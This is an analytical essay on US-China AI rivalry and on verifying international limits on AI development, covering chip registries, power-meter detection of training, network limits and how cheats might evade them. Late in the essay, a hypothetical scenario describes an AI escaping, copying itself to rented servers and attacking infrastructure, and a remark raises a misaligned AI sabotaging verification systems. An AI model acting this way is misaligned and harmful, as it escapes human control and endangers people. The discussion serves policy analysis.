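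There is much less public evidence about what Beijing knows of Chinese laboratories. The Communist Party can probably demand more from companies than Washington does, but access to a laboratory doesn't give officials a reliable test of what its models can do. Managers may also have reasons to tell officials what they want to hear. Each government might know surprisingly little about its own country's progress when it tries to judge the other's.

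### Why honest statements are hard to believe

Even if Washington knew exactly how large its lead was, it might not tell the truth about it. A country that is behind can exaggerate its progress to deter an attack or get better terms in talks, while one that is ahead can understate its progress so that its rival neither hurries nor turns to sabotage. Fearon's 1995 article on war argues that governments can also fail to reach a settlement that would suit both because each has private information about its strength and an incentive to misrepresent it.

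For example, suppose a war would do each country damage equal to 15% of what is at stake, and each privately believes it has a 70% chance of winning. Each would reject any settlement that gave it less than 55%, and no settlement can give 55% to both. The two estimates can't both be right, but neither country can correct the other's mistake just by claiming to be strong, because a weak country would make the same claim.

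Denials have the same problem, so Beijing should give much more weight to evidence that Washington didn't choose to provide. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50% chance that an American project is about to break away, meaning that it will soon be too far ahead to catch. If Washington would always deny a false accusation and would deny a true one 90% of the time, a denial should lower Beijing's estimate only to 47%. Now suppose Chinese spies would detect a real breakaway 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If they found nothing, Beijing's estimate should fall from 50% to 17%.

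Governments also can't see each other's intentions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes a country on course for a decisive strategic advantage. That country knows whether it would use the advantage to violate its rival's sovereignty, but the rival does not and may attack out of fear. The rival learns little from a promise of restraint, because an aggressive government can make one as easily as a peaceful government can. The leading country would be more convincing if it reduced what it could gain from domination. An aggressive government would lose a great deal by doing this, while a peaceful one would lose almost nothing because it never meant to dominate.

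### The judgement behind each exit

Each exit depends on a judgement that these problems make difficult, and a mistake in either direction can be costly.

| Exit | The question | If a government is too confident | If it is too fearful |
|---|---|---|---|
| American dominance | Is my lead large enough? | It makes demands it can't enforce | It cuts safety work that it had time for |
| Early handoff | Is my AI trustworthy? | It gives control to misaligned AI | It holds back a safe system and may lose its lead |
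| Escalation | Is my rival about to break away? | It is unprepared when the rival succeeds | It attacks a project that was no threat |
| A later deal | Is the other side cheating? | A covert project gets ahead | It abandons a deal that the other side was keeping |

An attack and a handoff are especially hard to undo. A government that wrongly thinks its lead is too small can correct that belief when it gets better evidence, but it can't reverse a missile strike.

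### Would more information help?

In her chapter of a collection with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the period before AGI is the most dangerous, because governments don't know what their rivals have or how they would react. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, governments would have less time and less reason to misjudge each other if AGI arrived faster and they could follow its progress through published tests and signs such as energy use. She also hopes AGI could simulate crises and show leaders how a rival might interpret their actions.

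Kreps's case for openness is stronger than her case for speed. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, expects fast competition to make developers cut corners on safety and security. Speed can also make companies more secretive. McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions partly by arguing that publishing the causes of its acceleration would show others how to go faster. Kreps assumes that governments can observe progress reasonably well, and she places full AGI 15 to 30 years away. If AGI is much closer, governments may have to build the openness she relies on during the period she wants to shorten.

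Clearer information can also frighten a rival. Rendall and colleagues think a country would be especially likely to risk war if it could see that the other side's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. It would know that its chance to attack was about to disappear. Clearer information can embolden the leader too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* suggests that a confident front-runner might be more willing to race if everyone knew exactly what superintelligence required, whereas under uncertainty neither side can count on winning. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowledge of capabilities can also lead teams to take more risks.

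Secrecy, by contrast, tempts countries and companies to speed up. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that a country that fears a rival's secret intelligence explosion may start its own first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds a similar effect among companies that have agreed to slow down. The longer a company can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build before rivals respond, and the more tempting it is to break the agreement. A company secretly moving at twice the agreed pace would gain six extra weeks of progress if rivals noticed after six weeks, and six extra months if they noticed after six months.

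#### Opening up the research

The AI Futures Project proposes a radical remedy called total research transparency. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights". Outsiders would see training code and designs, and could run the same experiments as the companies' own researchers. Planned Obsolescence argues that this would make rules much easier to write and enforce, because scientists could look for problems nobody had thought to ask about and rival companies could report violations. It would also reduce the reward for racing, since a company could not keep a new method to itself for long.

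Planned Obsolescence supports the proposal but acknowledges that companies would have to give up enormously valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. A covert project could also use the published methods without publishing its own. Kreps calls this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that opens up while its rival stays closed may put itself at a disadvantage. Access to chips would still limit what China could do with American methods, but the proposal makes most sense as part of a deal that also restricts how both countries use their compute.

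Delaney mentions that people who want mutual sabotage to deter a race could use a cruder method and leave laboratories less than perfectly secure, so that rivals can see inside. Beijing might trust what its spies found more than what Washington told it. But security weak enough to let Chinese spies measure an American project would probably also let them, and spies from other countries, steal from it.

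In a narrower exchange, each government could disclose how fast its project is moving without explaining how to copy it. It could report the capabilities of its unreleased models, the size of its training runs and how much of the research AI was doing. METR's review of Anthropic comes close to this, since METR published an estimate of the acceleration but withheld many of the causes. But readers have to trust METR's judgement, and Beijing has little reason to rely on an American non-profit that depends on American companies for access. Inspectors from both countries would be more convincing, if the two governments could agree on what to let them see.

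The exchange would be safer if it began early. While neither country is close to pulling far ahead, regular disclosures can reassure both and give each reason to expect that the other would notice if it suddenly sped up. If Washington waited until an intelligence explosion was under way, its first honest report might convince Beijing that it had only weeks left to act.

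## Can limits on AI development be verified?

Neither government can take the other's word about its progress, so an agreement to limit AI development would need verification, a way for each side to check that the other is complying. According to Marsh, inspectors would have to find any chips that a country had not declared and show that nobody was using the declared chips for forbidden training. They would need to do both, because a country could train a forbidden model in either an inspected data centre or a secret one.

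Both tasks concern chips because chips can be counted. A large training run needs many thousands of specialised processors, whereas an algorithm fits on a memory stick. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that any government trying to cheat has plenty of money and skill. They still think countries could probably verify many kinds of agreement, even at short notice, if their leaders wanted it enough. Most of the technical methods they describe need years of research first, but physical access to data centres can often replace those methods.

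### Finding undeclared chips

Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory rather than rely on searching for secret data centres. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to a United Nations brief (2025). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) adds that only three companies produce the fast memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits.

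A chip registry would take advantage of these bottlenecks. Each new chip would get an entry when it left the factory, and its owner would update the entry whenever the chip moved, failed or changed hands. Inspectors at factories and data centres could then check whether the numbers balanced:

chips made = chips installed + chips in storage or transit + chips destroyed + chips missing

If factories had made 1,000,000 chips and inspectors could account for only 985,000, the inspectors would know that 15,000 were missing, but not where they were. A government could try to divert chips before anyone registered them, buy them through front companies, or report working chips as scrap.

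The paperwork for regulating AI chips could start now. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, compares it to American controls on medicines such as Xanax, whose makers and sellers must register and accept inspections. According to the essay, the Trump administration introduced rules in January 2026 that already require chipmakers to identify their customers and check that those customers identify theirs.

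Chips already in use are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers using public sources had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. The researchers could attribute another 1.12 million to China, but not to a specific owner. They had identified the buildings that housed only 15% of the chips. Governments should be able to do better, because the researchers looked only for large sites and had no access to sales records or spies.

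Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that, despite existing controls, smugglers brought chips with the combined compute of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total compute. Investigators can document individual sales, but on a much smaller scale. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. It also found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that reached China and Hong Kong through other Asian countries. At the roughly $30,000 per chip that the universities and institutes paid, those shipments would have contained about 450 chips.

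Export controls are a hard test of whether a chip registry could work, because Beijing doesn't cooperate with them. Under an agreement, Chinese officials would help count the chips and punish private smugglers, but they wouldn't help if the government itself were hiding chips.

#### Satellites and electricity

Satellites can recognise a data centre by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten consider them reliable for sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but less so for smaller ones. A project with 300,000 H100s would need about 300 megawatts, but if it divided the chips among 31 buildings, each would fall below the threshold. It could also put the chips in a factory that already had a large electricity supply and would be expected to give off heat.

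Inspectors could look for hidden chips by comparing the electricity that power stations generate with what known customers use. A cheat could generate its own power or exaggerate how much a real factory consumed. Such checks use existing equipment, but they become less useful as developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail before factory controls or monitoring of declared sites do. They also find that the eight proposals they compare focus more on declared sites.

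A country might hide its chips under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers how searchers might find such a site by its heat, noise or appearance. It is unclear whether anyone could build one large enough to train a frontier model.

#### Spies and whistleblowers

A secret project needs engineers, electricians, guards and suppliers, and any of them might talk. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well, partly because they can reveal many kinds of cheating. Intelligence agencies already recruit insiders, but an agreement would also have to protect anyone who came forward.

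Suppose 500 people know about a project and each has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reveals it that year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99%. That falls to about 39% if only 50 people know, or if 500 know but threats reduce each person's chance to 0.1%. A ruthless government could therefore keep a project secret for some time by keeping it small and frightening its staff, but the chance that someone had revealed it would grow each year.

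### Checking declared chips

Inspectors could begin by visiting a data centre to count its chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart think governments could do this immediately. But cameras can't show which program a chip is running, and an operator could lie about it.

If no other method gave enough confidence, a country could switch off its chips and let the other side's inspectors confirm it, a last resort that *The Closing Window* (2026) describes. Koopmanschap and Barten think this option makes declared chips the easier half of the verification problem, because a shutdown would work even if monitoring were unreliable. But it would be extremely expensive, since the chips would earn nothing while they were off.

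The more technical methods are meant to avoid that drawback. Most would let a data centre run existing models (inference) but not train new ones. The two differ physically. In training, thousands of chips work on the same model and repeatedly exchange corrections to it, whereas in inference a small group of chips can answer a user without exchanging anything with the rest of the data centre.

#### Power meters

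During ordinary large-scale training, the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. Their electricity use rises and falls with this cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows the cycle even when its speed drifts. The method needs only a meter, outside the operator's control, on the building's power supply. In simulations where the operator didn't try to disguise the training, it detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

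Kimpson and colleagues then tested eight ways of hiding the cycle. Only one defeated the detector, by enormously varying the amount of work in each round. In its strongest form, this hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute readings, but over a day the detector still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute to get the same result in small-scale training, which would stretch a 100-day run to 193 to 367 days on the same chips.

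Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean about one false alarm a day if inspectors monitored 1,000 honest data centres, so an alarm should lead to a visit before any sanctions. Other programs with a similar pattern of electricity use can also set off the detector. Kimpson and colleagues used simulated electricity readings, so the method still needs a trial in a real data centre with a team trying to fool it.

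Sensors closer to the chips can detect more. Kimpson and colleagues cite an experiment in which a probe on a chip's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. Software that used the chip's own sensors reached 98%, but its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest cases when the operator disguised the work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a related idea by comparing the current an Nvidia H200 draws with the work its operator has declared. The recordings include training hidden among declared inference. These sensors would be harder to install than a single meter, because inspectors would need access to the racks.

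#### Slower networks

Scher and Thiergart are particularly hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. For example, engineers could link 128 chips to one another at high speed but give the group only a slow connection to everything else. That connection would carry text easily, but not the corrections needed for training. Inspectors would have to check the cables but wouldn't need to see any code.

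Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and a correction to each takes one byte. If a group can send 10 megabytes a second, sending a full set of corrections takes 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Ordinary training exchanges a full set roughly every second.

A cheat could compress the corrections and send them less often. The developers of Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, compressed theirs 146-fold and exchanged them only once every 30 steps. If the same method worked for a trillion parameters at four bytes each, a set of corrections would shrink to about 27 gigabytes and take 46 minutes to send. If each 30 steps took five minutes, training would run at about a tenth of its normal speed. But Covenant-72B used only 20 groups of chips, and a frontier project would need thousands.

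The limits would therefore make training much slower but not impossible. They would also hinder some legitimate uses, such as generating video, which sends far more data than text. Inspectors could also regularly erase each group's memory to wipe out any progress on training a forbidden model. In an early test, erasing one rack of chips took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes unerased. Erasure isn't practical yet, though the slower connections could be ready fairly soon.

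#### Re-running the work

An operator could also keep a log of every job and let inspectors rerun a random sample. If the declared program and inputs didn't produce the recorded outputs, the log would be false. Inspectors would need a complete record of the data going in and out, which *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes taking from the data centre's connection to the outside world. Even with this evidence about the work, someone would still have to decide whether the rules allowed it.

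If inspectors repeat a fraction *f* of the jobs, their chance of picking at least one of *k* false entries is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If inspectors repeat one job in every thousand, they have a 63% chance of catching a cheat who has falsified 1,000 jobs, and a 99% chance if 5,000 were falsified. If the rules limited the size of each job, a large training run would need far more than 5,000, so inspectors could check a huge data centre with a small one.

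A cheat might instead declare its real program but disguise training as something harmless, and inspectors might not recognise a new training method. The repeated job must also give exactly the same result as the original, which ordinary AI software does not guarantee. The AI company Thinking Machines has solved this for its own training, with a slowdown of about 5%.

Deciding where to repeat the work is harder. China would not want to send its models to an American computer, and the United States might not believe the results from a Chinese one. Scher and Thiergart say a data centre that both sides trust would be hard to achieve. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes a design that wouldn't need one. It also warns against checking only totals, such as the share of compute that goes to training, because a cheating country could hide a lot of development inside them.

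#### Checks built into the chips

To help verify a chip's location, inspectors' servers could send it a coded question and time the answer. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answered within two milliseconds would have to be within 300 kilometres of the server. Each chip would sign its answers with a secret key, but someone who extracted the key could use another device to answer while the real chip was somewhere else.

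Chips can also run programs in a sealed area that even their owner can't look into. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that Nvidia's H100 already has this feature. It could in principle let a developer prove that a model had passed a safety test, or that a training run had stayed below a limit, without revealing the model. But detailed checks still require someone to see the customer's code or data. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that chips could also report which data and training techniques a developer had used.

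Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a government. They prefer to add a second, secure processor to each chip, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Until somebody does this and a hostile team fails to break it, on-chip checks will be the least ready of these methods.

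### How reliable are Plan A's figures?

The AI Futures Project's proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, relies on most of these methods. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) argues that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, that the technology for monitoring them would take one to two years to prepare, and that a project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

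The 98.5% figure is a forecast, and nobody has achieved it. The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating, if it began a year before the deal. The 98.5% figure is close to the pessimistic end of that range. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently.

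In the supplement, the 98.5% is a share of the world's compute, but *Introducing Plan A* applies it to China's own chips. This makes a large difference. If 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, China had about 2 million. If each of the world's 20 million frontier chips is counted as one H100, the unaccounted-for 1.5% would be 300,000 chips, equal to about 15% of China's total. Washington might then be able to account for only about 85% of the chips in China.

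The median estimate of smuggling is also more than twice those 300,000 chips. The forecast could still be right, because many smuggled chips are probably in ordinary commercial data centres, where inspectors could find them. But smuggling on that scale would mean that much of the count depends on records that somebody has already tried to falsify.

One to two years is plausible for power meters and network limits but more ambitious for secure chips. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of less than two years covers only one version of one device. *Introducing Plan A* is by someone who has recommended grants to organisations that develop this technology, so he knows the field well but isn't a disinterested judge.

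The decade describes how slowly a hidden 1.5% would progress, not when dangerous AI will need so little compute that nobody can track it. *Introducing Plan A* treats untrackable AI development as a separate risk and expects it to become pressing within a few decades. Members of the team behind the plan estimate about a 10% chance that a covert project's AI would match top human experts by 2040 without the project being caught, and about a 50% chance that the deal itself would collapse or seriously weaken by then.

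### What could a covert project train?

A chip like the H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training project might use 40% of that. A covert project with 300,000 of them would therefore perform:

300,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations a second

In 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the project could complete about 10²⁷ operations. *AI 2027* estimates that training GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fiftieth as many. In the same scenario, OpenBrain in late 2025 has a public model trained with 10²⁷ operations and enough new data centres for a training run of 10²⁸.

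| Size of training run, in operations | Example | Time for 300,000 hidden H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 | 2 days |
| 10²⁷ | OpenBrain's public model in late 2025 | 96 days |
| 10²⁸ | The run OpenBrain's new data centres allow | 2.6 years |
| 10²⁹ | Ten times larger again | 26 years |

A site with 10,000 H100s, the smallest that satellites reliably detect, would need 58 days to train a model with as much compute as GPT-4. GPT-4 is long out of date and doesn't pose the dangers of transformative AI, but inspectors enforcing a treaty against training on that scale would have to search much smaller buildings.

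These times are for one successful run. A project trying to build superintelligence would take longer, because it would also need compute for experiments, failed runs and AI researchers, and it would have to do all of this without help from outside companies.

The danger from a covert project also depends on how advanced the permitted AI is. If an agreement froze training runs at 10²⁶ operations, a covert project could use ten times that much computation in just over three months, and might then have the best model in the world. If the agreement allowed runs of 10²⁹, the same project would be far behind. The police, armies and companies it might want to attack would have better AI than the project did, and many more copies of it running.

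For this reason, *AI 2040* lets the permitted stock of chips keep growing while it restricts new algorithms, which a covert project could copy more easily. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world by the start of 2029, with about half of them used for AI research. In one branch, China hides 500,000, which is more than in the 1.5% example but only 0.25% of the total. The legal researchers have 200 times as many. A complete halt would need a more thorough search, because legal AI development would stand still while the covert project advanced. But a large legal stock would be dangerous if the deal collapsed, since both countries could immediately use it for unrestricted training.

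### What a chip count would miss

Better algorithms would shorten all these times. If the compute needed for a given result fell by two-thirds each year, a model that once took 10²⁸ operations would take about 1.1 × 10²⁷ after two years. The covert project could then train it in 107 days instead of 2.6 years. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors could review training code and data for forbidden improvements. They could also check that nobody was using permitted models for restricted research. These checks wouldn't stop people from improving algorithms in a data centre that inspectors didn't know about.

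Distributed training would make that data centre harder to find. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with as few as 5,000 chips might together carry out a large run, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small sites. A covert project could divide 300,000 chips among 60 of them. Distributed training is still difficult in practice. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralised run has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used proper AI chips. The plan estimates that a cheat using ordinary phones and computers would need 5% to 10% of all such devices in the world to train one frontier model, which no government could arrange in secret.

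Governments will be reluctant to let a rival's inspectors into military sites. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, considers detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices to be among the hardest to agree on. An agreement could exempt weapons and still ban large groups of chips from military bases, but inspectors would need some way to check the bases. It could also allow each country a small number of unmonitored military chips, though these might be used for cheating. If 1.5% of the world's compute had already gone undetected, a quota of 1% would raise the unmonitored total to 2.5%.

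Companies have secrets to protect too. Suppose inspectors repeat a company's work on a computer that can send out only 1,000 bits a second. Smuggling out a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would take more than 250 years, but a one-megabyte document explaining how to train it would take just over two hours. The limit protects the model's weights very well but does little to protect the training methods, which may be worth more to a rival with its own chips.

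### Lessons from nuclear arms control

Treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union limited missiles, bombers and submarines, which each side could count using satellites and on-site inspections. Unlike missiles, the chips that train a forbidden model also have civilian uses, such as running customer service software. Inspections of civilian nuclear power are a closer comparison, because uranium can fuel either a reactor or a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency accounts for nuclear material much as a registry would account for chips.

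The International Atomic Energy Agency's experience in Iraq supports Koopmanschap and Barten's concern about hidden sites. Inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities in the 1980s, but they discovered the extent of its secret weapons programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. AI inspectors would have a further disadvantage. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb doesn't fall much from year to year, but the computing power needed to train a given AI model does, so a hidden stock of chips that is too small today could become large enough without anyone adding to it.

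Nuclear inspectors have also had to check secret objects without learning how they work. One method compares a warhead's radiation with a recording from a genuine warhead, using a computer that shows inspectors only whether the two match. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* draws on this work. The comparison is harder for AI because developers constantly change their programs and would need to supply new recordings, whereas a type of warhead can stay the same for decades.

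A treaty can be limited to what inspectors are able to check. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, largely because they couldn't agree on inspections. Project Vela, an American research programme, was already developing better ways to detect explosions. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* takes Vela as a model for research on AI verification. Amodo sells equipment for this research, so it would benefit from the spending, but it also asks for independent teams to attack the methods and publish what they find, including failures.

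The two governments could start that work before they agree on any limits. The Washington think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. American and Chinese engineers could begin at a data centre that holds no valuable secrets, where one team would try to hide a training run and the other would try to find it. A registry of new chips should start at the same time, because every unregistered chip sold adds to the stock that inspectors would later have to find.

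## Why not race first and negotiate later?

The fourth exit is a deal that the United States and China reach only after years of racing. It appeals to people who think the two countries will eventually need an agreement but see no reason to sign one while the danger is uncertain and the United States is ahead. Marsh expects such a deal to be harder to verify and negotiate than an early one. Evidence from 2026 strongly supports his claim about the growing number of chips, but gives less support to his claim about China's independence in making them.

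### The growing stock of chips

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the world's total stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025.

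This growth matters for a late deal because some chips go missing every year. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. That was about 3% of the world's stock, which implies a stock of about 22 million. The stock tripled in 2025, so about 15 million of the 22 million were new that year. Suppose 3% of each year's new chips also disappear, sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, and nobody finds or retires any chips. Then sales in 2026 would add about 37 million to the stock.

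| End of year | World stock (H100-equivalents) | Missing | Time the missing chips would need for a training run of 10²⁹ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 22 million | 0.66 million | 12 years |
| 2026 | 59 million | 1.8 million | 4.5 years |
| 2027 | 150 million | 4.5 million | 1.8 years |
| 2028 | 380 million | 11.4 million | 8 months |

The missing share stays at 3%, so legal projects would still have 32 times as many chips as hidden ones. But the missing stock grows 17-fold in three years, which would matter most under a deal that froze the size of legal training runs.

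In the same example, starting a chip registry a year later would more than double the number of missing chips that inspectors have to look for. If the registry cut losses to 0.1% of new chips from the start of 2027, about 2.1 million would be missing at the end of 2028, compared with 4.7 million if it started a year later.

### Chips made in China

By July 2026, Chinese companies supplied more than half of China's AI chip market, but Nvidia still dominated the training of frontier models (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). Huawei expects to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, according to UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, a Taiwanese news report based on the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Chinese chipmakers plan to raise output of advanced wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, from about 30,000 a month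 in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030.

These quantities are still small by world standards. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites estimates from the Institute for Progress (IFP) that Huawei will produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, and projects that it will be around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. Even if Beijing hid every AI chip Huawei made in 2026, that would probably be less than the 3% of world output in the example.

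China's share might not rise much by 2030 either. If China met the wafer target, its wafer output would grow about 1.75-fold a year. To keep up with the world's current growth in computing power, it would also have to get about 40% more computing power from each wafer every year.

Chinese independence in chipmaking makes verification harder mainly because it removes records that other countries can check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, and Epoch AI treats the gap as a sign of smuggling. A chip that goes from a factory in Shanghai to a data centre in Inner Mongolia leaves no customs records abroad. Washington can ask Nvidia for its sales figures, but it would need Beijing's consent to inspect Huawei's suppliers. Huawei is adding two dedicated chip plants whose ownership is unclear, according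 to *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* in Tom's Hardware.

Beijing could solve much of this problem by agreeing to have its chip production recorded, since chip factories are few and hard to hide. If relations were too bad for it to agree, the years of unrecorded production would be difficult to reconstruct later.

### Would each side know and trust less?

Outsiders can currently estimate China's compute in more than one way. One analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk added up shipments, smuggling reports, Chinese production and access to Western cloud services, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague estimated the compute that China's AI services seemed to need and got 2.8 million. The second analyst warns in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. Both methods would also become less reliable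 if companies published less about their work.

But rivalry gives governments more reason to spy. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a guest post by Fist, Khan and other IFP researchers on the blog Noahpinion, recommends that American intelligence agencies form a joint organisation devoted to Chinese technology and track foreign compute much as they track the material for nuclear weapons. Washington might therefore know more about Chinese AI after several years of racing, though Beijing would hardly trust Washington more.

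Competition already seems to be damaging trust. Xiao, of Tsinghua University, writes in *Beyond the AI Race* that the language of a race is changing how policymakers, companies and the public in both countries understand the relationship. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that selling China Nvidia's fourth-best product would keep the country dependent on American technology. According to UDN, senior Chinese officials considered this an insult, and regulators privately told companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang reportedly warned large AI companies that anyone who refused to use Chinese chips was a traitor.

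Disputes over chips could also make China distrust proposals for verifying a deal. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American export controls partly to the idea of governing AI by restricting computing hardware. A Chinese official who knows this history might see a chip registry as one more way to hold China back.

Countries with bad relations can still reach an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty limiting missile defences in 1972, 23 years after the first Soviet nuclear test. By then both had large arsenals, and neither expected to escape retaliation if it attacked the other. An AI deal negotiated late in the race might lack such a stable balance if one country was about to reach superintelligence.

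### How fast could the two governments agree?

The talks that produced the 1972 treaty took two and a half years. If AI research ran at five times its old pace, talks that long would span twelve and a half years of ordinary progress, and the negotiators might agree on limits for systems that were obsolete before anyone signed.

Advanced AI could also defeat the inspections. Scher and Thiergart cite a security standard in which the most dangerous attackers are state operations, each equivalent to about 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. A government with AI at the level of human experts might assign 100,000 AI systems to such an attack. These systems might break the encryption that protects inspectors' data, or find a way to make chips outside the supply chain that inspectors were watching. AI could also improve some checks, but secure hardware takes a long time to replace,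 and a misaligned AI guarding the verification system might sabotage it. Scher and Thiergart think it is probably futile to try to design verification now that would withstand superintelligence.

High stakes can also make governments move faster. Scher and Thiergart imagine a late-2020s incident in which an AI system escapes, copies itself to rented servers and attacks critical infrastructure, killing hundreds of people. Other countries help shut down every copy, and the US and China then agree to restrict new training runs. Governments have sometimes acted quickly after a disaster, but this scenario depends on an AI dangerous enough to frighten them but weak enough for them to stop.

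### What could waiting gain?

A visible disaster would give political leaders evidence they lack now. Marsh wrote in 2025 that only a handful of people across the US government understood what was going on in AI. Leaders who don't expect superintelligence have little reason to use their political influence to prevent a race to build it, and they might abandon a deal if they saw no danger that it protected them from.

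Waiting could also help negotiators restrict the right thing. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart focused on the size of training runs because researchers did not yet understand AI safety well enough to measure danger more directly. The following year, models improved largely without bigger training runs. A 2024 treaty that limited only their size would have missed much of the progress it was meant to control. This is a good reason to be cautious about permanent rules, but the two governments could sign an early deal that lets them revise the limits as they learn more.

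Negotiating later might also allow better verification. Fist and colleagues say no method is mature and that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide are working on the problem. They warn that without better tools, slowing AI development could come to mean pausing it. But the tools will improve only if someone develops them, and the number of missing chips would keep growing in the meantime.

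The United States might also have more bargaining power later. Fist and colleagues think it could extend its lead from about eight months to more than two years, partly by tightening export controls and stopping Chinese companies from training on American models' outputs. They cite an industry estimate that stopping this training might add seven months, which would bring the lead to about 15. Tighter export controls would then have to add about nine more to reach two years, but they claim only that greater compute would add "several months". They acknowledge that even a two-year lead would be fragile, because China could steal the leading model.

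The compute needed to train a model of a given ability may also be falling tenfold or more each year. At that rate, a hundredfold American advantage in compute would delay China's access to a given capability by about two years. If the United States planned to race first and negotiate later, it would have to negotiate while it still had that lead.

### How a stronger fallback changes the talks

A country's fallback is what it can expect if talks fail. A weak fallback makes a country more willing to sign a deal, so the United States might get China to negotiate by improving its own chances in a race. Marsh accepts this argument but cautions that the United States needs a deal less if it expects to do better in a race, and that its preparations can frighten China.

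Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a deal would be worth 100 in total, with 70 going to the United States and 30 to China. A race has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe, so it is worth only 60, of which the United States at first expects 40 and China 20. In the last line of the table, the larger American lead also leaves more time for safety work, which cuts the risk of catastrophe to 20% and raises the value of racing to 80.

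| Situation | US fallback | China's fallback | US gain from the deal | China's gain from the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the US extends its lead | 40 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| The US extends its lead | 50 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| The lead also makes racing safer | 65 | 15 | 5 | 15 |

Extending the lead doubles China's gain from the deal, which could matter a lot if Beijing had been stalling. But when the lead also makes racing safer, the United States gains only 5 from signing. If growing mistrust then reduced the deal's value from 100 to 75, perhaps because each country expected the other to cheat, no agreement would satisfy both. The United States would want at least 65 and China at least 15, a total of 80.

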